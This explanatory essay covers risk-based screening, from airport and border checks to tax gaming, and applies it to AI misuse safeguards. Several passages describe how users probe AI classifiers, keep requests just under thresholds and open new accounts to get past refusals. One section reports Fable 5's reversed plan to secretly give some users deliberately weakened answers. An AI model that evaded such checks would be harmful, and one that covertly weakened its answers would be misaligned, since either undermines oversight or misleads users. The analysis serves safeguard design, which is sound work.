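| Everyone once, riskiest first, with a record | 5.5 | 55.5 | 30.5 |

Checking in proportion to risk directs half of all checks at ten people. This finds the wrongdoer quickly if he is one of the ten, but otherwise officers keep searching the same ten innocent people and take almost twice as long to find him as they would by checking at random. The square-root rule limits this repetition by giving the ten a quarter of the checks.

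Keeping a record of who has been cleared (the last row of the table) matters more than using the square-root rule. The record cuts the average search from 80 checks to about 30, whereas the square-root rule, the best possible sampling rule without a record, only cuts it from 100 to 80. Press treats the full ordered search as something an authoritarian government might do, and asks how well a society can manage if it rejects such a search on moral or practical grounds.

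Press also allows for checks that can fail. If a check on person i would recognize the wrongdoer only with probability sᵢ, the best qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ. At equal risk, a screener should therefore check people more often when their wrongdoing is harder to recognize, rather than concentrate on whatever is easiest to spot.

### Meng's reply

In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng disputes a popular version of the argument that Press published in 2010. He first points out a technical mistake. When the authorities can check many people in each round, the square-root formula can give the riskiest people a probability of being checked above one. The correct solution is to check those people with certainty and apply the square-root rule to the rest.

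Meng's larger objection is that Press minimizes the wrong quantity, the average number of checks. That average matters to a government hunting someone who will keep passing through its checkpoints, but a terrorist who brings a bomb to the airport has to be stopped on that trip. The authorities should therefore minimize the chance that the terrorist gets through unchecked, which is the sum of pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) over everyone. With M checks available, the best strategy is to check only the M riskiest people.

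Meng illustrates this with 880 people and 220 checks. The percentages under each strategy are the shares of the group that get checked.

| Group | Risk per person | Group's share of the risk | Riskiest first | Square-root rule | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | 1 in 100 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 200 people | 1 in 400 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 25% |
| 640 people | 1 in 6,400 | 10% | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
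| **Chance of escape** | | | **15%** | **33.75%** | **75%** |

Checking the riskiest people first covers the top group and 180 of the 200 people in the middle group. The 20 left over carry 5 percent of the risk and the bottom group carries 10 percent, so the terrorist escapes 15 percent of the time. The square-root rule misses half of the middle group (25 percent of the risk) and seven-eighths of the bottom group (8.75 percent), so the terrorist escapes 33.75 percent of the time. Uniform sampling misses three-quarters of everyone, so the terrorist escapes 75 percent of the time. The square-root rule cuts the chance of escape by more than half compared with uniform sampling, and checking the riskiest first cuts it by more than half again.

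### What changes with more rounds

Press and Meng are really describing different numbers of chances to catch someone. Suppose the authorities hold L rounds of checks, with the same probabilities each time and no record of earlier results. Person i avoids every check with probability (1 − qᵢ)ᴸ, so the chance of escape is the sum of pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᴸ. Meng derives the strategy that minimizes it. For more than one round, each person's chance of avoiding a given check should be proportional to

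pᵢ^(−1/(L − 1))

except that the least risky people may get no checks at all. As L grows, the exponent approaches zero and the differences between people disappear, which leaves uniform sampling. Applied to the 880 people, the formula gives these results.

| Rounds | Best check rate, top 40 | Middle 200 | Bottom 640 | Escape, best strategy | Escape, square-root rule | Escape, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
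| 1 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 15% | 34% | 75% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 56% |
| 5 | 69% | 56% | 12% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 24% |
| 10 | 49% | 40% | 19% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.6% |

With five rounds, someone in the top group has a 69 percent chance of being checked in each round and a 0.3 percent chance of never being checked, so further checks on that group would achieve almost nothing. Someone in the bottom group still has about an even chance of never being checked, so extra checks do the most good there. With 50 rounds, the best rates are 30, 28 and 24 percent, close to the uniform 25.

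Knowing the risks remains useful however many rounds there are. In this example, the best strategy always keeps the chance of escape below about a third of what it would be under uniform sampling. But after many rounds both chances are tiny, and uniform sampling is more practical because it doesn't require estimating anyone's risk.

Repeated rounds put a strategy that never varies at a much greater disadvantage. If the authorities checked the same 220 people in every round, the chance of escape would stay at 15 percent, because the other 660 would never be checked. Uniform sampling would overtake this strategy in the seventh round.

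All of these figures assume accurate probabilities, which Scientific American calls "a tall order". If the scores were pure noise, checking the 220 highest would let the terrorist escape 75 percent of the time, the same as random selection. If wrongdoers scored lower than average, perhaps because they had learned what raises a score, checking the highest scores would do worse than random selection. Meng warns that terrorists may game any strategy that isn't uniform, and does not offer the example as an argument for strong profiling. Only measurement can show whether a real score beats random selection.

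### Greece's border tests

Greece provides unusually good evidence that selecting by risk can catch more than selecting at random. It reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 but could test only about one arriving household in six for COVID-19. New laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to obtain, as the designers of Greece's testing system explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. The government had planned to test travelers at random, but from August to the end of October it instead used a system called Eva to choose whom to test. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe Eva in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*.

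Travelers filled in a form at least a day before arrival, with details including their country and region of origin. Eva grouped them into types by origin and used about two weeks of recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each type. Each day it divided more than 5,000 tests among the types at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. It picked travelers at random within each type. Laboratories returned the results in one or two days, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

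Eva ranked each type of traveler by a score that rose with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about it. Testing only the types with the highest estimated rates would soon have left the system with no recent results for the others, and an outbreak in one of them could have gone unnoticed. The designers adjusted the system so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days, roughly the number needed to tell an infection rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.1 percent. For most of the season, about 40 percent of tests went to travelers whom a purely risk-based system would have passed over. Most of these tests went to medium-risk types, so the average estimated infection rate among the people tested was only about 20 percent lower than under a purely risk-based system.

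Eva spread its checks broadly, as Press advises, but it did so because the risks were uncertain and kept changing. Press assumes that the authorities already know everyone's risk, and recommends spreading checks so that the same people aren't checked repeatedly.

Greece never ran random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to estimate what random testing would have found. Suppose Eva tested 60 percent of arrivals from some country and found 12 infections, while random testing would have covered 15 percent of them. Random testing would then have found about three infections. The researchers made this correction for each country and day and added up the results.

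The method works here because travelers of a given type were chosen for testing at random. Border agents chose only 0.6 percent of arrivals for testing on their own judgment, and the researchers left those out. The method also needs some tests from every country, because weighting cannot estimate infections among travelers from a country with no tests. The exploratory tests, which kept the risk estimates current, therefore also made the evaluation possible.

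| Season | Share of arrivals tested | Infections random testing would have found, relative to Eva | Eva's gain over random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and September | 18% | 54% | 1.85 times |
| October | 31% | 73% | 1.36 times |

The peak-season figure of 54 percent is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, and the October figure by about 11. Bastani and colleagues attribute most of the drop in October to the larger share of travelers tested. Randomly testing a share f of arrivals finds about that share of infections, so no system can find more than 1/f times as many, and Eva would have had no advantage if Greece had tested everyone. The limit was about 5.4 in the peak season and 3.2 in October.

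A crude risk score captured only part of the gain. Testing travelers according to the cases, deaths or positive-test rates reported by their home countries would have found 69 to 80 percent as many infections as Eva did in the peak season. The national figures often arrived late, and they described whole populations rather than the younger, healthier-seeming people who went on holiday. Eva learned from data on the same kind of travelers it screened.

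Two features of the Greek case favored risk-based selection. A laboratory test gave a fairly objective answer within two days, so errors in the system's estimates showed up quickly. Travelers who were infected but had no symptoms generally did not know it, so they had little reason to disguise where they came from.

### Behavior detection at US airports

The TSA's behavior detection program, SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques), had neither advantage. Officers watched passengers in the checkpoint line for signs of stress, fear or deception, and each sign added points to a passenger's score. If the score reached a threshold, officers searched the passenger and conducted a casual interview. They called the police if the score rose further or they found something such as a forged document. The TSA began testing SPOT in 2003 and deployed it widely in fiscal 2007. By fiscal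 2012, the program had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million.

In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security published a study comparing 23,265 passengers selected under SPOT with 71,589 selected at random. Depending on the outcome measured, SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, meaning one who carried forged documents or seriously prohibited or illegal items, or whom the police arrested. This appears to be a far larger gain than Greece's.

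The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the comparison could not show whether SPOT worked. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) lists several problems with how the TSA collected the data:

- The study covered 43 airports whose local officials had decided to take part, instead of the planned sample of 143.
- The TSA gathered 61 percent of the random sample in July, August and September 2010, but only 33 percent of the SPOT sample, although the mix of travelers changes with the season.
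- Some officers did not select at random. At one airport they called out numbers that came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Staff at several airports left out types of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search.
- The officers knew how each passenger had been selected, and may have searched the random ones less thoroughly.

The most serious problem was that only passengers who met a police officer could be arrested, and SPOT passengers were more likely to meet one. A passenger selected under SPOT started the search with enough points to have crossed the first threshold, while one selected at random started with few or none. Both needed the same total before officers called the police on the basis of behavior. Most of the SPOT arrests were for reasons such as outstanding warrants, public intoxication or suspected illegal entry, while every arrest in the random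 group involved forged documents or prohibited or illegal items. A randomly selected passenger with an outstanding warrant might have gone on to the gate without meeting the police.

Because of these flaws, it is unknown whether SPOT had any advantage over random selection, or how large it was. Later figures do not help much. In fiscal 2011 and 2012, officers at 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals, which led to 365 arrests, or 0.6 percent. That precision is low, but it cannot be compared with chance without knowing how many randomly selected passengers would have been arrested after the same treatment.

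Research on behavioral cues gives reason to expect a small advantage. GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, covering more than 400 studies, which found that people identify deception from such cues about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GAO also described a 2010 study of a similar program in another country, in which passengers selected for their behavior were more likely than randomly selected passengers to be sent for further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes, and they concluded that the result had more to do with profiling than with behavior.

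The officers also applied the cues inconsistently. Their referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that people could interpret some of the behaviors differently. The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding and disputed its analysis. GAO had agreed that some of the cues were statistically related to the study's outcomes, but considered the data too unreliable to support a conclusion. The TSA later revised its list, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 revised cues.

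Greece could credibly compare risk-based and random selection because every traveler took the same laboratory test, however the system had chosen them. In the SPOT study, the selection method also affected how closely officers looked afterward. An AI company that wants to compare flagged exchanges with random ones should mix them and hide from its reviewers which are which.

### Where AI safeguards have to choose

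An AI company can score all its traffic with a probe like Anthropic's, which uses little compute. The second-stage classifier uses more, so the company has to choose which exchanges to run it on, and people can read far fewer exchanges than either classifier can process.

Selecting by risk clearly makes sense at the second stage. In the earlier hypothetical safeguard, the first classifier passed on about 5.5 percent of traffic, including 95 percent of harmful exchanges. The same amount of traffic picked at random would have included only 5.5 percent of them, about a seventeenth as many. The potential gain is larger still for human review. If reviewers can read one exchange in 10,000, selecting by risk could catch up to 10,000 times as many harmful exchanges as selecting at random. In Greece, the maximum gain was about fivefold. The actual gain depends on how well the score predicts harm,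 and the SPOT program shows that an organization can rely on a score for a long time without finding out how well it works.

Comparing risk-based selection with random selection is also harder for AI companies than it was for Greece, where about two travelers in 1,000 tested positive. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains one harmful exchange on average, and reviewers may disagree about whether it is harmful. A company still needs random checks to discover what its classifier misses, but it may need a great many.

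Whether Press's or Meng's model fits better depends on the misuse. A user who needs a single dangerous answer resembles Meng's terrorist, so a company with limited review capacity should review the highest-scoring exchanges before the answer goes out. Someone who runs a scam through the same account for months is closer to Press's wrongdoer. The company will have many chances to detect the scam, and the damage grows each day until it does, so it makes sense to minimize the average time to detection.

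Developing a weapon probably falls somewhere between the two. It may take dozens of exchanges over several weeks, and the company may need to catch only one of them before the user has learned enough. This makes it more valuable to review some lower-scoring accounts, which a fixed threshold does not do. A classifier will usually give similar requests similar scores, so a user whose requests stay just below the threshold can send any number of them without a review, like the 660 people in Meng's example whom nobody ever checks. Reviewing some lower-scoring accounts at random would give the company a chance of eventually catching such a user.

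Press's result also depends on the authorities forgetting whom they have cleared, but an AI service that keeps account records can record this. Without a record of past reviews, a virologist whose ordinary work triggers the classifier would take up reviewers' time again and again, like the ten high-risk people in the invented example. Storing an account's flags but not the outcomes of its reviews would make this worse, since each false flag would raise the account's apparent risk and nothing would lower it.

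Suppose an account has a 1 percent chance of being malicious, and a reviewer would recognize 80 percent of malicious accounts. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. An unreviewed account with a 0.5 percent chance is then a better use of the next review. Recording the result lets reviewers move on to accounts like that one instead of rechecking those with the highest original scores.

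A cleared account can't stay cleared indefinitely, however, because its owner may later misuse it or someone may steal it. A user with a bad record can also open a new account with no record. The 0.2 percent figure applies to the account on the day of the review and becomes less reliable over time. A sudden change in the requests made from the account would be a good reason to review it again.

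## Can wrongdoers learn what triggers a flag and avoid it?

Wrongdoers can often learn what triggers a flag and avoid it, and tax records show firms doing this on a large scale. Once wrongdoers learn how to lower their risk scores, screening by score loses its advantage over random selection. How much this harms the screener depends mainly on how much a wrongdoer loses when an attempt fails, and on how well the unavoidable basic check works.

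### Probing a fixed profile

In *Carnival Booth*, a paper for an MIT course, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argue that a fixed profile can make an airport less secure than random searches. They were criticizing CAPPS, the airlines' first prescreening system. The government kept the profile secret, but passengers could tell when officers took them aside. A terrorist group could therefore send members through screening, learn which ones the system didn't flag, and assign the attack to one of them.

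In their example, an airport can search 8 percent of passengers closely. They assume that the basic check catches an armed attacker 25 percent of the time and the closer search 75 percent. If the airport picks all its selectees at random, it catches

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

of attackers. If it instead gives 6 percent of passengers a closer search because of the profile and 2 percent at random, an attacker whom the profile never flags faces only the random searches. The airport then catches

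0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%

A profile that all attackers can evade thus catches three percentage points fewer of them than random selection. But if it flagged half of all attackers, the airport would catch 51 percent of them, 22 points more than with random selection. On these numbers, the profile is worth using unless there is more than an 88 percent chance that all attackers can evade it.

Chakrabarti and Strauss think that a capable group would almost always beat it. In their simulations, the profile lost its advantage after a small number of test trips, and a more accurate profile made little difference. The argument needs several assumptions, some of which Martonosi and Barnett identified later:

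- A person's score stays about the same between the test and the attack.
- The group has many members, and the system flags each of them independently of the others.
- Testing is safe, because officers have no reason to arrest a flagged traveler who carries nothing illegal.
- The group has the money and patience for trial runs.
- Nothing it learns from them persuades it to give up.

Some evidence supported these assumptions in 2002. The September 11 hijackers had taken practice flights, and terrorists arrested around that time came from varied backgrounds. The assumption that members of a group are flagged independently is harder to defend. If intelligence services know that five people are connected, the system may flag all five, so a larger group gains little from having more members who can test it.

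### When testing the system discourages an attack

Martonosi and Barnett's main objection concerns the last assumption. A terrorist who tests the system may get bad news and call off an attack that could have succeeded. Their model has five main quantities:

- C is the probability that prescreening classifies a terrorist as high risk.
- r is the share of low-risk passengers who get secondary screening at random.
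- p₁ is the probability that primary screening stops the attack.
- p₂ is the probability that secondary screening, which includes primary screening, stops it.
- T is the deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the terrorist will go ahead.

An attempted attack succeeds with probability

(1 − C)(1 − r)(1 − p₁) + (C + (1 − C)r)(1 − p₂)

The first part covers an attacker who gets only primary screening, and the second covers one who gets both.

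In one example, a lone terrorist knows that he has a 60 percent chance of being rated high risk (C). He also knows that screening would stop him 20 percent of the time if he is rated low risk (p₁) and 85 percent of the time if he is rated high risk (p₂), and that no one rated low risk gets the stricter screening (r = 0). He will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25 percent. Without testing the system first, he expects to succeed 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41 percent of the time, so he attacks. If he does test it, there is a 60 percent chance he learns that he is rated high risk, and he gives up because his chance of success is only 15 percent. Otherwise he learns that he is rated low risk and attacks with an 80 percent chance of success. Testing therefore lowers the overall chance of a successful attack by nine points, to 0.4 × 80% = 32 percent.

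This result depends heavily on the threshold. The next table keeps the other numbers and changes only T.

| Lowest acceptable chance of success (T) | Successful attack without a test | Successful attack with a test |
|---|---|---|
| 15% or less | 41% | 41% |
| Above 15%, up to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| Above 41%, up to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who cannot be deterred will attack even after a bad test result, so his testing doesn't help the defender. Testing hurts the defender when the attacker is cautious, because he would not have attacked without a test, but a good result gives him the confidence to do so. Elsewhere in the paper, Martonosi and Barnett treat thresholds as evenly spread between 25 and 75 percent. Averaged over that range, the attacker in this example succeeds 13 percent of the time without a test and 32 percent with one. If C and p₂ are both 50 percent,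 which they consider a defensible guess, the averages are almost equal, at 52 and 52.5 percent. Testing can therefore help the defender, but their own assumptions give no reason to think it usually will.

The benefit also disappears quickly if the attacker has accomplices. Suppose the terrorist in the original example belongs to a group whose members can each test the system, which flags them independently. The group attacks if at least one member goes unflagged.

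| Members who test | Chance that at least one is unflagged | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 64% | 51% |
| 3 | 78% | 63% |
| 5 | 92% | 74% |

Two members are enough to raise the figure above the 41 percent for an attack without testing. A better profile can delay this. If C were 90 percent and the threshold 20 percent, an attack would succeed 21.5 percent of the time without testing and about 15 percent of the time after two members had tested the system. With three members, the advantage would be gone.

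### Improving the check everyone gets

Martonosi and Barnett also use the model to ask which part of the system to improve. Random selection of low-risk passengers is rare enough to leave out, so the chance Q of stopping an attempted attack is approximately

Q = p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁)

Let e = p₂ − p₁ be the extra detection that secondary screening provides. A one-point improvement in primary screening raises Q by one point if secondary screening improves by the same amount. A one-point improvement in the profile raises Q by only e points, because flagging a terrorist helps only to the extent that secondary screening finds what primary screening misses. A one-point increase in e raises Q by C points.

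They guess that C is 50 percent, p₁ is 20 percent and p₂ is 50 percent, which makes Q 35 percent. Raising Q to 40 percent would take a five-point improvement in primary screening, a ten-point increase in e, or a 17-point improvement in the profile. Deterrence adds to the gain because some terrorists who would have tried now stay away. If their thresholds are spread between 25 and 75 percent, the same five-point rise in Q lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 52 to 42 percent.

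The comparison favors primary screening partly because of what it holds constant. If better metal detectors helped at the primary stage but found nothing that the secondary search would have missed, each point of improvement would raise Q by only 1 − C, or half a point, which is still more than the 0.3 points from the profile. The model also leaves out cost, and improving a check that millions of people go through by one point may be much more expensive than improving the profile by one point.

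Chakrabarti and Strauss argue the opposite side but reach the same conclusion. When the basic check catches 25 percent of attackers, their random system catches 29 percent overall. If the basic check caught 40 percent, the random system would catch 42.8 percent. Even with a profile that attackers had completely beaten, the airport would then catch 40.7 percent, far more than random selection catches with the weaker check.

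In an AI service, the model's refusal training and the first-stage classifier apply to every request. Account risk scores resemble a passenger profile, since they help only with users the company has already singled out. A malicious user can escape a bad score by opening a new account, but the classifier will still score their next request. The airport model suggests improving the refusal training and the classifier first, unless improving the account scores is several times cheaper.

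### How firms respond to closer monitoring

Terrorist attacks are too rare to show how often attackers adapt. Tax authorities have much better data, because thousands of firms report figures every year and some misreport them.

Spain has a special tax unit for firms with annual revenue above 6 million euros. Firms above and below this threshold face the same tax rates and rules, but the unit has more auditors per firm. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunch just below the threshold to avoid the unit. Economists detect bunching by comparing the actual distribution of revenues with an estimate of what it would be without the threshold, usually a smooth curve. An excess of firms just below the threshold suggests that some moved there on purpose.

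The 2015 working paper by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez covers 1995 to 2007, when the threshold did not change, and includes more than 80 percent of registered businesses with revenue between 3 and 9 million euros. They estimate that firms lowered their reported revenue by 94,000 euros on average, about 1.6 percent. Many firms could not or did not adjust, so those that did must have lowered theirs by more, between 276,000 and 520,000 euros.

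The accounts suggest that at least some firms stayed below the threshold by misreporting, rather than by legally selling less. If firms had only cut production, spending on both materials and wages should have risen as a share of revenue above the threshold. The wage share rose, but the materials share fell sharply. This fits firms below the threshold exaggerating their purchases and hiding part of their payroll. Bunching was also stronger among manufacturers and wholesalers than among shops and restaurants. Sales between businesses leave records that an auditor can match, so closer monitoring threatens a wholesaler more than a restaurant that sells to the public.

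The special unit was still useful despite the gaming. Firms above the line reported taxable profits of about 6 percent of revenue, compared with 5 percent for firms below it, and the gap extended well beyond the firms close enough to bunch just under the line. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that Spain would gain by extending the monitoring to smaller firms. A threshold is easiest to game for those already near it, and a firm with 20 million euros in revenue cannot plausibly report less than 6 million.

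When a tax authority checks one figure closely and leaves others alone, firms can offset a correction to that figure by adjusting the others, as happened in Ecuador. In 2011 and 2012, the country's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than customers, card companies and other sources had reported for them. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 10 to 20 percent of the firms filed a corrected return. Those that raised their revenue also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar, so their taxable profit rose by only about four cents. The most common adjustment was to "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could not easily verify. Because the notices concerned past years, the firms could only have been changing what they reported, not how they did business.

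Some of the notices included the revenue figure the authority had calculated, while others mentioned only a discrepancy. Among firms that filed corrections after seeing the figure, 36 percent reported exactly that amount. On average, they raised their reported revenue by 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy, compared with 36 cents for firms that had not seen the figure. Disclosing the figure led firms to correct the revenue the authority could check, but it also let them see how much they needed to admit.

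Other studies have found similar substitution. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite research finding that small US businesses reported higher expenses after card companies began reporting their sales to the tax authority. Carrillo and colleagues cite a study of customs in the Philippines, where stricter enforcement against one way of avoiding duty led importers to use another. An AI company could likewise see fewer flagged requests of one kind while the misuse continues in a form its classifier does not cover, so a fall in flags is weak evidence that a safeguard has reduced harm.

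### Cash deposits and card fraud

The CTR threshold is even easier to stay below than Spain's because it is public and fixed. The Treasury set it at 10,000 dollars in 1972 and, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), has never adjusted it for inflation. It was still 10,000 dollars in July 2026, when members of Congress from both parties pressed the director of FinCEN to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

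However, splitting up deposits to stay below the threshold can itself attract attention, because FinCEN tells banks to report it as suspicious. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) describes banks' software as so good at spotting this pattern that compliance staff find the resulting reports a bit of a nuisance. Criminal cash mixed with the takings of a real business is harder to detect. The threshold thus catches clumsy evaders, while more careful ones move to methods it was never designed to catch. We can't tell from the number of reports on split deposits how many people use those methods.

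How much people avoid a rule may also depend on who enforces it. In *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, Nershi (2024) applied bunching estimates to transactions from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges to study a new customer-identification requirement. Activity consistent with money laundering varied considerably between countries.

Payment fraud in Europe has shifted as well. European Union rules now require strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, so payers must confirm their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. In joint reports, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank have found lower fraud rates on card payments that went through this check than on those that did not. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of payments that skip the check rather than from authentication itself. Fraud rates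 were also several times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rules may not apply. The two institutions also warn about criminals who persuade account holders to make the payment themselves. Authentication does little against this, because the person confirming the payment is the customer.

### Testing an AI service

Anyone who wants to learn what an AI safeguard flags has several advantages over a terrorist testing an airport. An attempt costs very little, the answer comes within seconds, and the user can often replace a lost account. Deterrence is correspondingly weak. Suppose success is worth g to the user and failure costs l. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above

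T = l / (g + l)

If success is worth 1,000 times as much as the inconvenience of a refusal, T is about 0.1 percent. Almost no safeguard could make the chance of success that low for someone who keeps trying. Martonosi and Barnett's discouraged attacker is therefore a poor model of a user who risks only a refusal. The model fits better when a user could lose an account that took weeks of identity checks to get, or expects to be reported to the police.

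Repeated attempts can defeat a good classifier unless something limits their number. Suppose a safeguard detects 90 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 30 attempts has a 96 percent chance of getting at least one past it. If the company closes the account after three flags, the chance falls to 27 percent. But if the user opens ten accounts and the company treats them as ten different people, the chance returns to 96 percent. Linking the accounts, so that three flags in total close all of them, would bring it back to 27 percent.

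Similar requests usually get similar scores, so real attempts are not independent, and persistence alone achieves less than these figures suggest. A user who learns from each refusal could do better. A three-flag rule would also close the accounts of many virologists unless the company reviewed them first.

AI companies can change their screening much faster than airports can. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that CAPPS would keep the same profile for long periods, partly because the Justice Department reviewed it only occasionally. Anthropic, by contrast, narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published in The Batch newsletter, points out that outside test results may quickly go out of date because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. What an attacker has learned about the classifiers may go out of date just as quickly.

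A company that keeps records of past exchanges can also run an improved classifier on them and find accounts that the earlier version missed, whereas an airport cannot search last month's passengers. At launch, Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The company may ban the accounts it finds this way, but it is too late to withhold the answers. Retraining the classifier also needs examples, and flagged exchanges reveal little about the attempts that got past it.

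### Why Anthropic charges for some refusals

Anthropic began charging for some refusals that arrive before any output, to discourage repeated testing by making each failed attempt more expensive. When Fable 5 launched, these refusals were free and did not count against rate limits, according to the June 2026 version of *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers. Rate limits cap how much a customer can send in a given time, but they did not cap these failed attempts.

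Under the current version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, every refused request counts against the customer's rate limits. In the categories where Anthropic charges for early refusals, they cost the same as any other request.

The charge is too small to matter to someone who makes a few attempts. The guide's sample refusal uses 412 input tokens, which would cost about 0.4 cents at a hypothetical price of 10 dollars per million tokens. At that price, 100,000 such refusals would cost about 412 dollars. The rate limit is probably a more serious obstacle for a well-funded group, because the group would need more accounts, not just money, to get past it.

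Charging for refusals also makes innocent users pay for the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic therefore charges only in categories where, as of September 2026, it measures few false positives. Early refusals for cybersecurity remain free, and Anthropic warns users to expect many of them. This condition is sensible, but as with the German passenger flags, the measured false-positive rate depends on what counts as correct. If Anthropic counts a block as correct whenever the question could serve either medicine or weapons, the rate could be low even though many of the people charged are doing legitimate research.

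### The dispute over Fable 5's invisible safeguards

If people learn from flags, a company may be tempted to hide them. Anthropic planned to do this for one category of requests when it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It announced in the model's system card, a document about capabilities and safety, that some requests for help with developing advanced AI models would get deliberately weaker answers. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", in a passage quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). Fable 5 would still handle these requests, but the company would reduce the model's effectiveness, for instance by modifying the prompt. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

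AI researchers objected at once. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Critics worried that it would interfere with academic research. According to Fortune (2026), they also felt that it broke the basic expectation that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

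Anthropic reversed the decision the next day. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API developers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologized but kept the restriction itself. It noted that its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and said it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

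In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic's developer team explained the original decision to use invisible safeguards. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the team wrote, and making them robust takes time. According to the team, invisible safeguards could be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The team called this choice "the wrong tradeoff".

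The reasoning behind the tradeoff is similar to Chakrabarti and Strauss's. If users can see exactly when a safeguard activates, some will look for requests just outside its range, so the company has to widen the range to cover those, which also catches more innocent requests. Hiding the safeguard avoids this as long as users do not discover where it applies.

Probing was a real danger, but Anthropic's secrecy also removed a way of finding mistakes. A researcher who gets a refusal can complain, switch to another model or ask for an exemption. One who gets a deliberately weakened answer may assume the model can't do better, or publish a result that depends on that answer. People outside Anthropic would also have struggled to check the claim of very few false positives, because the researchers affected would not have known to report them.

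A company can be open about a flag without revealing everything behind it. Anthropic's API now returns the general category that led to a refusal, which is enough for an honest user to understand what happened and dispute it, but reveals less than the classifier's score would. The Ecuadorian firms that saw the authority's exact figure often reported that same amount, and a user who could see a score would have a similar target. A malicious user can still learn something from the category, so a visible safeguard still needs limits on repeated attempts.

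## Do reviewers miss more when most alerts are false?

People miss a target more often when it is rare, at least when they decide within seconds. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain the target. For someone reviewing flagged exchanges, prevalence is the precision of the flags. In the hypothetical two-stage AI safeguard, about 15% of the exchanges reviewers saw would be harmful if they saw only those flagged by both stages, compared with less than 0.2% if they saw everything the first stage flagged.

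People often use "alert fatigue" for three different effects. A reviewer who rarely sees a real case comes to expect none. A reviewer with too many alerts gets tired, whether the alerts are right or wrong. A reviewer who learns that a particular source is usually wrong may stop taking it seriously. These effects need different remedies. Shorter shifts might prevent tiredness but would not change what a reviewer expects to find, and more trustworthy alerts would be little help to someone with 500 cases to read in a morning.

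### Rare targets in the laboratory

In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched pictures that somewhat resembled x-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), ran a similar experiment but let half of their 20 volunteers press a key to reverse the answer they had just given. The volunteers looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each judged 1,400 displays, spending less than three seconds on each on average.

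| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Tools missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff infer that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They conclude that rarity does not affect errors when people can correct their answers, but their data don't quite support that. The miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

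Other researchers have found the effect hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including making people wait before they answer, filming them, and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Studies have found mixed results on whether having two people search the same picture helps.

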